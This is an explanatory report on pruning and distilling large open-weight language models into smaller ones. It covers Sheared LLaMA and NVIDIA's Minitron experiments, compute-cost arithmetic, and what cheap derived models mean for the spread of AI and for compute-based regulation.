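# Pruning large open-weight models into small capable ones: what it costs and what it means for the spread of AI

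## What pruning is and why its cost matters for the spread of AI

Pruning means removing parts of a trained neural network to make it smaller. After pruning a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, developers usually train what remains on more text until it recovers much of the ability it lost. The resulting small model can cost them far less than a similar one trained from scratch, because someone else has already paid to train the large one.

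That saving interests AI policy researchers as well as engineers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, which few organisations can afford. Pruning does not produce a leading system, but it may let people with modest budgets turn an expensive model into a decent small one of their own. That would change who can build AI and what regulators can keep track of.

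### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this using parameters, which are numbers learned during training. An "8B" model has eight billion of them. Most parameters are weights, which set the strength of connections between units of the network, and people in the field use the two terms almost interchangeably. Training from scratch starts with random weights, runs text through the network and adjusts the weights to make each prediction slightly more accurate.

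Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with the same design. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the most common test subject in pruning research, has 32 layers, according to *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Each token passes through the stack as a list of 4,096 numbers, a length called the hidden size. In each layer, 32 attention heads bring in information from other tokens. Each head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes their contents in that proportion. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, expanding the 4,096 numbers to 14,336 intermediate values, called feed-forward channels, and reducing them back to 4,096. A developer can cut layers, heads, channels or positions in the 4,096-number list.

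A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of a single one. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a model with 128 experts that uses four for each token. An older example, Mixtral 8x7B, has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it therefore does as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model but takes up as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter one. Deleting experts is appealing because it frees memory while still letting each token pass through as many experts as before.

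### What open weights allow

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Pruning requires access to those parameters. Users of a closed model cannot prune it because they can only send in text and receive text.

An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and some, including Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences. Anyone retraining a pruned model therefore usually has to find other training text.

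Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. A hosting site can delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's machines, and the original developer cannot make anyone switch to a corrected version. Safeguards are weaker because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests, and nobody monitors what they do next.

### Ways to get a small model

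Somebody who wants a small model has five main options, and pruning is only one of them.

| Route | What it requires | What shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | Text, often trillions of tokens; by far the most compute | Nothing; the model is small from the start |
| Prune and retrain | A parent model's weights; a little text to choose the cuts; usually billions of tokens for retraining | The number of parameters |
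| Distil | A larger model's probabilities or its written answers; compute to run that model and to train the small one | Nothing in the larger model; a separate small model imitates it |
| Quantize | The weights; little or no text; little compute | The number of bits per weight |
| Download a small model | A release by somebody else, under a usable licence | Nothing |

Pruning removes parts of a large model, the parent, to make a smaller one, the derived model. The developer normally runs a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the parent to measure which parts matter least. The pruning ratio is the share of the parent's parameters that are removed.

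Structured pruning removes whole layers, heads or channels and leaves an ordinary network of smaller dimensions. Xu and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B this way at a nominal ratio of 50 per cent. Dropping 16 of the 32 layers took it from 8.0 to 4.5 billion parameters. Keeping every layer but narrowing the hidden size to 3,072 and the feed-forward network to 9,216 channels arrived at the same total. (Half the layers hold less than half the parameters because about a billion parameters sit outside the layers, mostly in the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back.)

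Sparse pruning sets individual weights to zero without changing the network's shape. At a given pruning ratio, it does less damage than structured pruning because it can select what to remove more finely, but it also gains less in practice. *Structured Pruning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wohlwend and Lei, 2019) explains that common hardware handles matrices with scattered zeros badly, so removing many weights may bring little extra speed, and that the file has to record the positions of the surviving weights. Some chips do support a regular pattern, such as two surviving weights in every four. Still, structured pruning is usually more relevant for running a model on a cheaper machine.

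Distillation has two forms. Logit distillation trains the small model to match the larger model's full set of next-token probabilities, which normally requires access to the larger model's weights. Output distillation uses only text that the larger model wrote, so it also works with closed models. Developers often combine logit distillation with pruning by removing parts of a copy of the larger model, then training what remains to match the original's probabilities.

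Quantization is the easiest of these methods to apply. Reducing an eight-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per weight to four shrinks it from about 16 gigabytes to about four. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 120 combinations of compression methods on four model designs with two to seven billion parameters. Eight-bit quantization alone saved 40 to 45 per cent of memory and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on English-language benchmarks. Combining methods was riskier. Pairing one four-bit format with a simple form of pruning broke the model in all 16 combinations tested, and its output looked fluent but made no sense.

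Developers often have easier options than pruning. A developer who only needs to reduce a model's memory use can quantize it in an afternoon, and one who wants a general-purpose model of three billion parameters can probably find one to download. Pruning is worth the effort when nobody has released a model of the right size and quality, or when the developer wants to control what goes into the model.

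### How to estimate the cost

Researchers and regulators count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. For a language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Running text through the model without training it, which engineers call a forward pass, costs a third as much:

forward pass ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Jared Kaplan and colleagues popularised the rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In the forward pass, each weight takes part in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires a backward pass to work out how each weight should change. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it has to cover both the weights and the inputs of every layer, as *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a code-writing model, explains. The backward pass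 therefore adds about four operations, bringing the total to about six per weight per token.

The European Commission (2025) uses the same formula in its guidelines on the AI Act. In one of its worked examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens requires 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A forward pass over the same text would require about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. The training would take roughly 42,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at half their peak speed, or about two and a half weeks on a hundred chips.

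Training compute depends as much on the number of tokens as on the number of parameters. Another model on the Commission's list has only 600 million parameters, yet it took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens. A small model can therefore take a lot of compute to train, mostly because of the amount of text. Pruning reduces this compute because the pruned model starts with weights that already hold much of what its parent learned, and its developer hopes to need only a small fraction of the tokens.

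The rule is rough. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training AI models, puts the constant between 5 and 8 and uses 6 as a baseline. The rule also leaves out the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text. That part is small as long as the hidden size is well above a twelfth of the text's length in tokens. With a hidden size of 4,096, it hardly matters for passages of 8,192 tokens but would dominate for passages of 100,000. For an MoE model, the rule applies to the number of parameters that each token uses, not the total.

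### From digit recognition to language models

Pruning is much older than language models. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla pruned a network at AT&T Bell Laboratories that read handwritten digits, many of them from US zip codes. They argued that the right measure of a weight's importance is how much the network's error would rise without it, which they called its saliency. They considered a weight's size a poor guide, although deleting the weights closest to zero was the obvious way to shrink the network.

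Testing every weight separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effect of deleting each one. Once training has converged, the error is at a minimum, and small changes to a weight in either direction raise it. How steeply it rises depends on the curvature of the error with respect to that weight. For a weight *u* with curvature *h*, setting the weight to zero raises the error by an estimated *hu*²/2. A large weight may therefore be expendable if its curvature is small. The estimate ignores interactions between weights, and it tracked the real error well only for about the first 800 deletions. Retraining offset much of the damage from further deletions, and they removed about 1,500 of the network's 2,578 parameters, or 60 per cent, with almost no loss of performance. When they removed an entire layer from an earlier, larger version, it misread slightly fewer digits than before.

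Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, restored the interactions between weights to the calculation and reported that simpler methods "often remove the wrong weights". Some sparse methods now applied to language models still use their refinement. The 1989 recipe of training, scoring, deleting and retraining is also still in use, largely unchanged.

By 2019 language models had grown large enough that researchers were pruning them too. Wang and colleagues halved the size of one, which raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.8 points. The model had about 100 million parameters, which was large at the time. Like earlier pruning work, theirs aimed to make an existing model cheaper to run.

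Pruning had been a way to reduce the compute needed to run a model. In *Sheared LLaMA* (2023), Xia, Gao and colleagues used it to reduce the compute needed to build one. They accepted that a heavily pruned general-purpose model would be worse than its parent, and instead compared its performance, and the compute needed to make it, with those of other small models. It beat comparable open models and took about 3 per cent of the compute of training from scratch. The worry about proliferation depends on this second use of pruning.

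### From cheap pruning to the spread of AI

Miller and Lohn raised an early version of the worry the same year in *Techniques to Make Large Language Models Smaller*, a short explainer for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The explainer describes seven techniques, some for building a small model from the outset and some for shrinking a large one, and includes two sentences on pruning. Miller and Lohn were concerned about models that are both small, which makes them easy to use, and open, which makes them easy to get. They expected this combination to speed up research, but also to lower barriers to entry, help competitors of the United States follow quickly, and make models harder to control through "policies such as compute-based export controls". They added that small open models were generally weaker than large proprietary ones.

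Applied to pruning, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers release the weights of large, capable models.
2. Anyone who has those weights can make a capable small model from them cheaply.
3. More people and organisations can therefore build capable systems.
4. Misuse becomes easier, and rules based on training compute catch fewer of the models that matter.

None of these steps is absurd, and they fit together, but each needs its own evidence. Even if experiments show that pruning saves compute, we still need evidence about who will use it. Nor can we determine whether the models are dangerous by counting downloads.

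The evidence is strongest for the supply of large open models. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. In August 2026 the gap in cyber capabilities was four to seven months, according to a UK government institute's analysis reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The supply depends on companies continuing to publish their models, which they are not obliged to do.

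It is harder to judge whether pruning is cheap, because that depends on the comparison. Three per cent of a very large sum can still be a large sum. The percentage also leaves out the cost of training the parent model, which is reasonable if the parent is free to download but misleading if the question is the total cost of producing a small model. And a cheap model supports the argument only if it can still do the things people worry about, or at least the things they want.

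Even if pruning is cheap and works well, it may add few new builders. Its effect depends on what the people who prune would have done otherwise. Many would have downloaded a small model that a large company had already made, perhaps by pruning one of its own. If most companies that prune could have trained a model from scratch anyway, pruning saves them money but barely changes the number of capable actors.

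*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current governance frameworks are not ready for the risks of open-weight models, because users can bypass the safeguards and nobody can recall the weights. That argument applies to the parent model as much as to anything derived from it. A malicious user with enough hardware can run the parent, which is usually more capable, so pruning mainly adds access for people with weaker machines. Pruning's effect on compute rules depends partly on how legislators write them. If a law counts only the compute used for retraining, a derived model will fall far below almost any threshold. If the law adds the compute that went into the parent, the same model can have a higher total than a small model trained from scratch.

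## Demonstrations: cutting a dense model down and retraining it

Most of the evidence that pruning is a cheap way to make small models comes from two projects. Xia and colleagues, at Princeton and Tsinghua universities, published Sheared LLaMA in October 2023. The following summer, researchers at the chip company NVIDIA published a method called Minitron, which they tried first on one of the company's own models and then, in August 2024, on models from Meta and Mistral. All the models pruned in these experiments were dense, meaning that each token uses all the parameters, unlike in an MoE model. Small models have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are out of date. The methods still matter because NVIDIA distributes tools that follow Minitron and because the headline figures for savings come from these two projects.

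### Learning which parts to cut

Xia and colleagues started from Meta's LLaMA2-7B, which has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, with 32 attention heads and 11,008 feed-forward channels in each layer. Before cutting anything, they fixed the shapes of two smaller models, of 2.7 and 1.3 billion parameters. The 2.7B model would keep all 32 layers but have a hidden size of 2,560, with 20 heads and 6,912 channels in each layer. They took these shapes, with small changes, from existing small models because they thought the designers of those models had already found a sensible balance.

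Earlier methods mostly fixed only the number of parameters to remove, and often left models with irregular shapes. CoFiPruning, for example, may leave different numbers of heads in different layers, which slows a model down. A 1.3B model made that way generated 51 tokens per second on one NVIDIA A100 chip, while a model with the regular shape generated 58. CoFiPruning's model predicted text somewhat better right after pruning, but about half a billion extra tokens of retraining removed that advantage.

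Xia and colleagues attached a mask to each part of the model to choose which parts to keep. A mask is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the part's output, so a mask of 1 leaves the output unchanged and a mask of 0 has the same effect as deleting the part. Each layer has a mask, as does each head and channel within it. Each of the 4,096 hidden positions also has one, which all the layers share. That makes about 357,000 masks for LLaMA2-7B.

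Training works by small adjustments, but a mask that is either on or off cannot be adjusted slightly, so the algorithm sets each mask using a random number. It shifts this number by an amount that training can adjust and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. It then stretches that range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Many masks therefore come out as exactly 0 or 1, but training can still change the shift gradually.

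Left to itself, training would keep nearly everything, since almost every part helps a bit. Xia and colleagues therefore added a penalty for missing the target shape. For the heads in one layer, with a target of *H* heads, it is:

penalty = λ(Σ*z* − *H*) + φ(Σ*z* − *H*)²

Here Σ*z* is the number of heads still switched on. The coefficients λ and φ are Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to impose a constraint on an optimiser. Training adjusts the model's weights and masks to reduce the prediction error plus the penalties, and adjusts the multipliers to increase the same total. At the start all 32 heads are on and the target is 20, so the layer has 12 too many. The multipliers grow, which raises the penalty for the surplus heads until the masks switch 12 of them off. The penalty is zero at exactly 20 heads. Similar penalties apply to the layers, the hidden size and the channels. Since the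 weights train at the same time as the masks, the remaining parts start adapting before the cut is final.

This procedure runs about five times slower than ordinary training, so Xia and colleagues used only 0.4 billion tokens for it and 50 billion for retraining afterwards. They did this even though their trials showed that more pruning helped. With a total of about five billion tokens, raising the number used for pruning from 0.2 to 1.6 billion improved the final perplexity from 7.46 to 7.08.

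### Retraining on a changing mix of text

Meta never published LLaMA2's training data, so Xia and colleagues retrained on RedPajama, a public imitation of the first LLaMA's training data. RedPajama combines seven sources: two large collections of web pages, code from GitHub, books, Wikipedia, scientific papers, and questions and answers from StackExchange.

The pruned model recovered unevenly across types of data. Its loss, which training reduces and which is the logarithm of perplexity, soon fell below the level expected for a model of its size on GitHub code. On C4, one of the web collections, it stayed well above the expected level. The researchers concluded that pruning preserves more of a model's knowledge of small, predictable domains than of large, varied ones. Retraining on RedPajama's original mix would therefore waste tokens on code that the model already predicted well.

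Their answer, dynamic batch loading, shifts the mix towards whatever is lagging. It needs a target loss for each domain. To get one, they measured the losses of Meta's 7B, 13B and 70B models, fitted a curve of loss against model size, and read off the value for an imaginary LLaMA2 of 1.3 or 2.7 billion parameters. (The curve has three unknowns and they had three models, so it was bound to fit. They concede that the estimates may be biased.) Every 400 steps of retraining, the algorithm measures how far each domain's loss is above its target. It calls this gap Δ, and sets it to zero for any domain that has already reached the target. It then updates each domain's share *w* of the training text:

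new *w* = old *w* × exp(Δ), divided by the sum of these products over all domains

Each update multiplies a domain's share by about 1.1 if its loss is 0.1 above target, or by 1 if it is on target, and then rescales all the shares to sum to 1. The change is small, but a full run has 128 updates and they compound. For the 1.3B model, C4's share of the text rose from 15 to 49 per cent.

The 2.7B model's coding ability suffered as a result. GitHub makes up 4.5 per cent of RedPajama but only 0.8 per cent of the text used to retrain the model. On HumanEval, a benchmark that runs a model's short Python programs against tests, the 2.7B model solved 4.9 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. Its parent solved 12.8 per cent, and OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, an open model of about the same size, solved 10.4 per cent. Predicting the next token in GitHub files well evidently did not guarantee that the model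 could write working programs.

### One point ahead of weak rivals

At the speed that Xia and colleagues reported, retraining the 2.7B model took about a week on 16 GPUs. They compared it with similar open models on 11 benchmarks of common sense, reading and general knowledge. It averaged 56.7, against 64.6 for its 7B parent and 55.7 for OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, a model trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. The pruned model beat OpenLLaMA-3B-v2 on seven benchmarks and lost narrowly on the other four.

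The project's publications give two figures, 3 per cent and 5 per cent, for how much training the pruned model needed relative to OpenLLaMA-3B-v2. The figures refer to different points in the same run. The pruned model caught up with OpenLLaMA-3B-v2 at 3 per cent, or 1/32, and led it by one point at the end of the run, when it had trained on 50 billion tokens, 5 per cent of OpenLLaMA's trillion. Neither figure includes the two trillion tokens Meta had used to train the parent model.

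Xia and colleagues respond to that last objection by pointing to TinyLlama-1.1B, a model trained from scratch on three trillion tokens. That is more than the parent's training and the pruning project used combined, yet TinyLlama averaged 50.0 and the pruned 1.3B model averaged 51.0. The researchers take this as strong evidence that pruning might be an inherently more efficient way to make small models. The evidence is weak, because TinyLlama is slightly smaller and was trained on different text, and the difference is a single point.

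The averages also obscure the largest loss, which was on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25. The parent scored 46.6 and the 2.7B model 26.4. Pruning had removed nearly all of the ability that MMLU measures, and retraining on 50 billion tokens had not restored it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 13.7 to 2.4. The rival small models did not do meaningfully better on either benchmark, and their MMLU scores ranged from 24.7 to 27.0. The pruned model was therefore "competitive" only with other weak models. By the middle of 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B scored 56.5 on MMLU with little more than half as many parameters.

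Xia and colleagues also continued training INCITE-Base-3B, an existing small model, for comparison with their pruned one. INCITE started ahead but levelled off, and the pruned model overtook it, although they admit that their settings for INCITE may not have been the best. They add that an existing small model may be the better starting point if it already performs nearly as well as the parent, a caveat that people who quote the 3 per cent tend to leave out. Pruning is worthwhile when the available large models are much better than the available small ones, as they were in 2023.

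### Scoring parts without training

Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, asked whether a company could train one large model and derive the smaller models in its range from it. They started with NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 15B, which had been trained on eight trillion tokens. They rejected learned masks because these require backward passes through the whole model, which take a lot of memory and compute. Instead they ran 1,024 samples of text forward through the model and recorded how strongly each part responded. In the version that NVIDIA now packages as a tool, each sample has 4,096 tokens, so the total is about four million tokens, or 1 per cent of the number Xia and colleagues used to learn their masks.

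Each kind of part has its own importance score:

| Part | Importance score |
|---|---|
| Attention head | The length of the vector that the head outputs |
| Feed-forward channel | The size of the channel's intermediate value |
| Hidden position | The size of the value at that position after normalisation, a step that rescales the list of numbers |
| Layer | The rise in perplexity when the layer is missing, or the block importance |

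Block importance measures how much a layer changes what passes through it:

block importance = 1 − average cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output

If a layer's output points in almost the same direction as its input, the similarity is close to 1 and the score is close to 0, so the layer looks expendable. One forward pass gives this score for every layer, whereas the perplexity score requires a separate run for each layer.

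Heads, channels and hidden positions each produce a value for every token in every sample, and these values have to be combined into a single score for each part. Muralidharan and colleagues averaged the absolute values within each sample, then took the square root of the sum of squares across samples. The choice of method mattered. When they used these scores to cut the 15B model to about 8B, its loss before any retraining was 7.18, compared with 10.55 when they used variance for both steps. Picking at random from the model's 256,000 possible tokens would give a loss of about 12.5, so even the best cut left the model performing very poorly.

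Retraining also changed which cuts looked best. A mixture of removing layers and narrowing them was ahead straight after the cut but fell behind within about 200 steps. After 1.8 billion tokens of retraining, removing half the layers gave a model with 9.4 billion parameters and a loss of 2.155, while narrowing the layers gave a smaller model, with 7.7 billion parameters, and a lower loss of 2.049. A model of similar size that started from random weights still had a loss of 3.953 after the same training, which gives some idea of how much the parent's weights help.

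Because early results were unreliable, Muralidharan and colleagues added a small search. They listed every shape within 5 per cent of the target size, using between 29 and 32 layers and a few common values for the other dimensions. This gave 15 candidates at the 8B size. They retrained each on 1.8 billion tokens, and the ranking kept changing until about step 300 of 400. The search used 27 billion tokens in all, more than a quarter of the 94 billion then used to retrain the winner.

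### Learning from the parent's probabilities

Ordinary training tells a model only which token came next. If the text reads "she poured a cup of tea", the model learns to expect "tea". The parent's probabilities also show that "coffee" would have been nearly as likely and "gravel" would not. Logit distillation makes use of all of them. At each position in the text, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions:

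loss = Σ *p*(*v*) × log(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, where *p* is the parent's probability for that token and *q* is the pruned model's. The loss is zero only when *p* and *q* are equal for every token, and training minimises its average over all positions. Muralidharan and colleagues got slightly better results with this loss alone than when they also rewarded the model for predicting the actual next token. Accuracy dropped significantly when they kept only the parent's 100 most likely tokens or fewer, so the probabilities of unlikely tokens apparently carry useful information. NVIDIA's *How to Prune and Distill Llama-3.1 8B* notes that the full set of probabilities is too large to store, so the parent has to run alongside the pruned model throughout retraining, which adds to the cost.

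Distillation does not always help. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) cites studies in which a small model copied its teacher's wrong answers, or learned poorly because the gap in capacity between the two was too wide. In the Minitron experiments, however, it worked well:

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 15B (parent) | 8 trillion | 66.6 | 48.5 | 35.4 |
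| Minitron 8B (pruned) | 94 billion | 63.8 | 51.3 | 31.6 |
| Nemotron-3 8B (from scratch) | 3.8 trillion | 54.7 | 24.0 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3 8B (from scratch) | over 15 trillion | 65.3 | 50.3 | 28.1 |

This result is far stronger than Sheared LLaMA's. The pruned model has about half its parent's parameters but scores less than three points lower on MMLU, and it performed about as well as Llama-3 8B, then a leading model of its size. The 94 billion tokens are about a fortieth of what NVIDIA had used for Nemotron-3 8B, though the saving across the whole family of models, parent included, is only 1.8-fold. Removing a smaller share of the parameters probably helped, since Xia and colleagues had removed 60 per cent from a weaker parent.

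Deeper cuts did more harm. Muralidharan and colleagues got a better 4B model by pruning in two stages, from 15B to 8B and then to 4B, and retraining after each. In a trial with equal compute for the final retraining, a 4B model cut from the 8B one scored 42.5 on MMLU, against 37.8 for one cut directly from the 15B parent. The finished Minitron 4B scored 58.6 on MMLU but only 24.1 on GSM8K. The much smaller Qwen2-1.5B scored 58.5 on GSM8K, so anyone who wanted a small model for arithmetic in 2024 would have done better to download an existing one than to prune a larger model.

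### Pruning somebody else's model

NVIDIA had trained Nemotron-4 itself and still had the training text. Outsiders usually have to use other text, which affects distillation. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) pruned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B, whose developers had kept their data private. When the researchers ran their own text through these parent models, the resulting probabilities made poor training targets. They suspect that word fragments occur with different frequencies in the two bodies of text, making the parents' predictions slightly inaccurate for the new text.

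Their remedy is teacher correction. Before distillation, they train the full-size parent on the new text for about 100 billion tokens, at a fifth of its original peak learning rate, so that it adapts without changing much. The parent's benchmark scores changed little. Mistral NeMo gained a point on MMLU and lost almost three on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. But the pruned model's loss was more than 6 per cent lower when it was distilled from the corrected parent instead of the original. Correcting the parent during distillation worked about as well as correcting it beforehand.

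Sreenivas and colleagues made two models of 4.5 billion parameters from Llama 3.1 8B, one by removing 16 layers and the other by narrowing every layer. For the first, they tried dropping the 16 layers whose removal raised the loss least, but the resulting model scored 50 per cent on WinoGrande, the same as guessing on a test with two options per question. Dropping an unbroken block near the end of the network raised the loss more but gave a score of almost 60 per cent, so they dropped the block.

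After 94 billion tokens of distillation, the narrowed model scored 60.5 on MMLU and the shallower one 58.7, compared with 65.3 for the parent. The gap between the two pruned models was much wider on GSM8K, where the narrowed model scored 41.2 and the shallower one 16.8, although further training to follow instructions reduced it. The shallower model's one advantage was speed. It handled 2.7 times as many requests per second as the parent, while the narrowed one handled 1.8 times as many.

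Of these experiments, this one is closest to the case that worries policy researchers, because the people doing the pruning had not trained the parent. Meta AI's *How NVIDIA is using structured weight pruning and knowledge distillation* (2024) calls the researchers "our partners" and presents the work as a benefit of openness. But NVIDIA is an unusual outsider, because Sreenivas and colleagues had their own curated dataset and used 32 servers with eight H100 chips each. Teacher correction also takes a lot of compute. For Llama it used as many tokens as retraining the pruned model did, on a network almost twice the size, and for Mistral NeMo it used 127 billion, according to NVIDIA's *Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B Model Delivers Unparalleled Accuracy* (2024). Sreenivas and colleagues suggest that fewer tokens or a lighter kind of fine-tuning might be enough, but left that for later work.

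The procedure has since become easier to repeat, because NVIDIA's packaged tool runs the pruning and distillation from short scripts. In one example, NVIDIA removed 12 of the 36 layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and distilled the remaining 6B model on about 90 billion tokens. The distillation took eight hours on 768 H100s. The pruned model scored 72.5 on MMLU, against 70.0 for Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. It is a useful model, but its higher score is to be expected given its larger size.

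### Different data, different dates

These projects show that a team with a good parent model, good training text and a moderate number of chips can quickly make a decent small model. They are much weaker evidence of how much pruning helped, because the pruned models also differed in other ways from the models they were compared with.

Sheared LLaMA's one-point lead over a model trained on different text is weak evidence for any particular cause, because the difference in text could account for much of it. OpenLLaMA's two 3B versions were each trained on a trillion tokens, but with different mixtures of text, according to the *OpenLLaMA* model page. The second version averaged 0.6 points more than the first on the benchmarks that Xia and colleagues used.

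Minitron 8B's lead is larger, at nine points on MMLU, but so is the difference in data. Nemotron-3 8B belongs to an earlier generation, and NVIDIA's model card describes 3.8 trillion tokens of training text in 53 languages. Minitron 8B had a newer parent and was trained on newer, more carefully selected text. A test by Muralidharan and colleagues shows how much the data can matter. NVIDIA had trained Nemotron-4 in two phases, with cleaner text in the second. Pruning the model from the end of the first phase and retraining it on text from both gave an 8B model that scored 54.7 on MMLU, the same as Nemotron-3 8B trained from scratch. Pruning the finished model and retraining it only on the cleaner text gave 61.9. The lower-scoring model still needed only 113 billion tokens of retraining, so pruning did reduce the training needed, but Minitron's higher MMLU score seems to have come largely from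 the second phase of data.

More surprisingly, the pruned 8B model in the Mistral experiment scored 36.2 on HumanEval, compared with 23.8 for its 12B parent. Removing a third of the network is unlikely to have improved its programming. Sreenivas and colleagues attribute the gain to their dataset, but that explanation is incomplete, because the parent still scored 23.8 after they had fine-tuned it on the same data.

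A few of the experiments did hold the data constant. Xia and colleagues pruned a Pythia model from 410 million parameters to 160 million and retrained it on Pythia's public training text. After 10 billion tokens it matched the 160-million-parameter Pythia trained from scratch by other researchers on 300 billion, and after 33 billion it was about two points ahead. They call these results very preliminary, and the models are tiny. Muralidharan and colleagues also ran a small equal-compute test at 4 billion parameters, in which pruning with distillation did better than starting from random weights.

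## Cost arithmetic: what the savings figures include and leave out

Xia and colleagues report that pruning took 3 per cent of the compute of training from scratch. Muralidharan and colleagues needed 40 times fewer tokens for each derived model than training from scratch would, but only 1.8 times less compute for their whole family of models. These figures measure different things, and none of them shows what a newcomer would have to spend. Estimating compute at six operations per parameter per token is enough to make them comparable.

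### When the parent counts

For Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B the sums are short:

| Training run | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the pruned model | 6 × 2.7 billion × 50 billion | 8.1 × 10²⁰ |
| A 3B model from scratch | 6 × 3 billion × 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10²² |
| The parent, LLaMA2-7B | 6 × 6.7 billion × 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10²² |

Retraining took about 4.5 per cent of the compute of the scratch run and 1 per cent of the parent's. When the pruned model matched OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, it had used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, just under 3 per cent of the scratch run's compute, so the headline saving is about the same whether measured in tokens or compute.

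Counting the parent's training compute reverses the result, because it and the retraining together come to 8.1 × 10²² FLOP, about four and a half times the scratch run. Anyone who wanted a single 3B model and had no parent to start from would have used less compute by training it directly.

Whether to include the cost of training the parent model depends on who is deciding. Meta had already trained LLaMA2-7B and would have done so whether or not anybody pruned it. That training was a sunk cost, so the parent was free for a university laboratory. A company that has no large model and is considering training one only to prune it would have to pay for all of the training.

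A middle course is to count only a share of the parent's training, in proportion to the parameters the derived model keeps. Xia and colleagues use similar reasoning in a thought experiment about choosing a parent. LLaMA2-7B was trained on roughly 285 tokens per parameter, so a random 1.3-billion-parameter piece of it would carry about 0.37 trillion tokens' worth of training. A piece of the same size from a 13B parent trained on the same amount of text would carry only 0.2 trillion. They take this as a hint that a larger parent may be a less effective starting point, but admit that information is unlikely to be spread so evenly. By the same reasoning, the 2.7B model's compute would include 40 per cent of LLaMA2-7B's training compute, or 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is still nearly twice that of the scratch run.

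### Forty times fewer tokens, 1.8 times less compute

NVIDIA's case is different because the company wanted the large model anyway. Muralidharan and colleagues compare two ways of producing a family of three models, with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters. They put the compute for one training step at 4.4, 2.5 and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives nearly the same numbers. One step covers 1,152 passages of about 4,096 tokens, or 4.7 million tokens, so for the largest model, with 15.6 billion parameters, the rule gives 6 × 15.6 billion × 4.7 million, or 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

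If all three models train for the same number of steps, the saving is:

(4.4 + 2.5 + 1.2) / (4.4 + 2.5/40 + 1.2/40) = 8.1 / 4.49 ≈ 1.8

The factor of 40 applies only to the two smaller models. Training the 15B parent takes 54 per cent of the family's compute, and pruning does not reduce that amount. Even if the derived models took no compute, the saving would only rise to a factor of 8.1/4.4, or 1.84. Better pruning methods therefore cannot improve this figure much, but making more models from each parent can. The saving also depends on the models' relative sizes. A company with one 70B model and one 8B model would save only about a tenth of its compute by pruning the smaller from the larger.

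The family's 1.8-fold compute saving also rests on a generous assumption, that all three models would otherwise have been trained on the same number of tokens. NVIDIA trained the parent on eight trillion tokens but trained Nemotron-3 8B on 3.8 trillion, and the factor of 40 comes from comparison with that smaller run. If the two smaller models had received 3.8 trillion tokens each, pruning would have reduced the family's compute by a factor of only 1.4.

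### The teacher's forward pass

All of these sums treat a token of distillation as if it cost the same as a token of ordinary training. It costs more, because the teacher has to process the same text too. The cost per token rises by this factor:

1 + teacher's parameters / (3 × student's parameters)

A teacher three times the size of its student doubles the compute needed for training. With a 24B teacher and a 3B student, a pairing that Mistral used in *Ministral 3* (2026), the student's own training takes 6 × 3 = 18 billion operations per token and the teacher adds 2 × 24 = 48 billion. The total of 66 billion is 3.7 times what the student needs alone. Distilling the 3B model on three trillion tokens, compared with training one from scratch on 36 trillion, therefore cuts tokens by a factor of 12 but compute by a factor of only 3.3.

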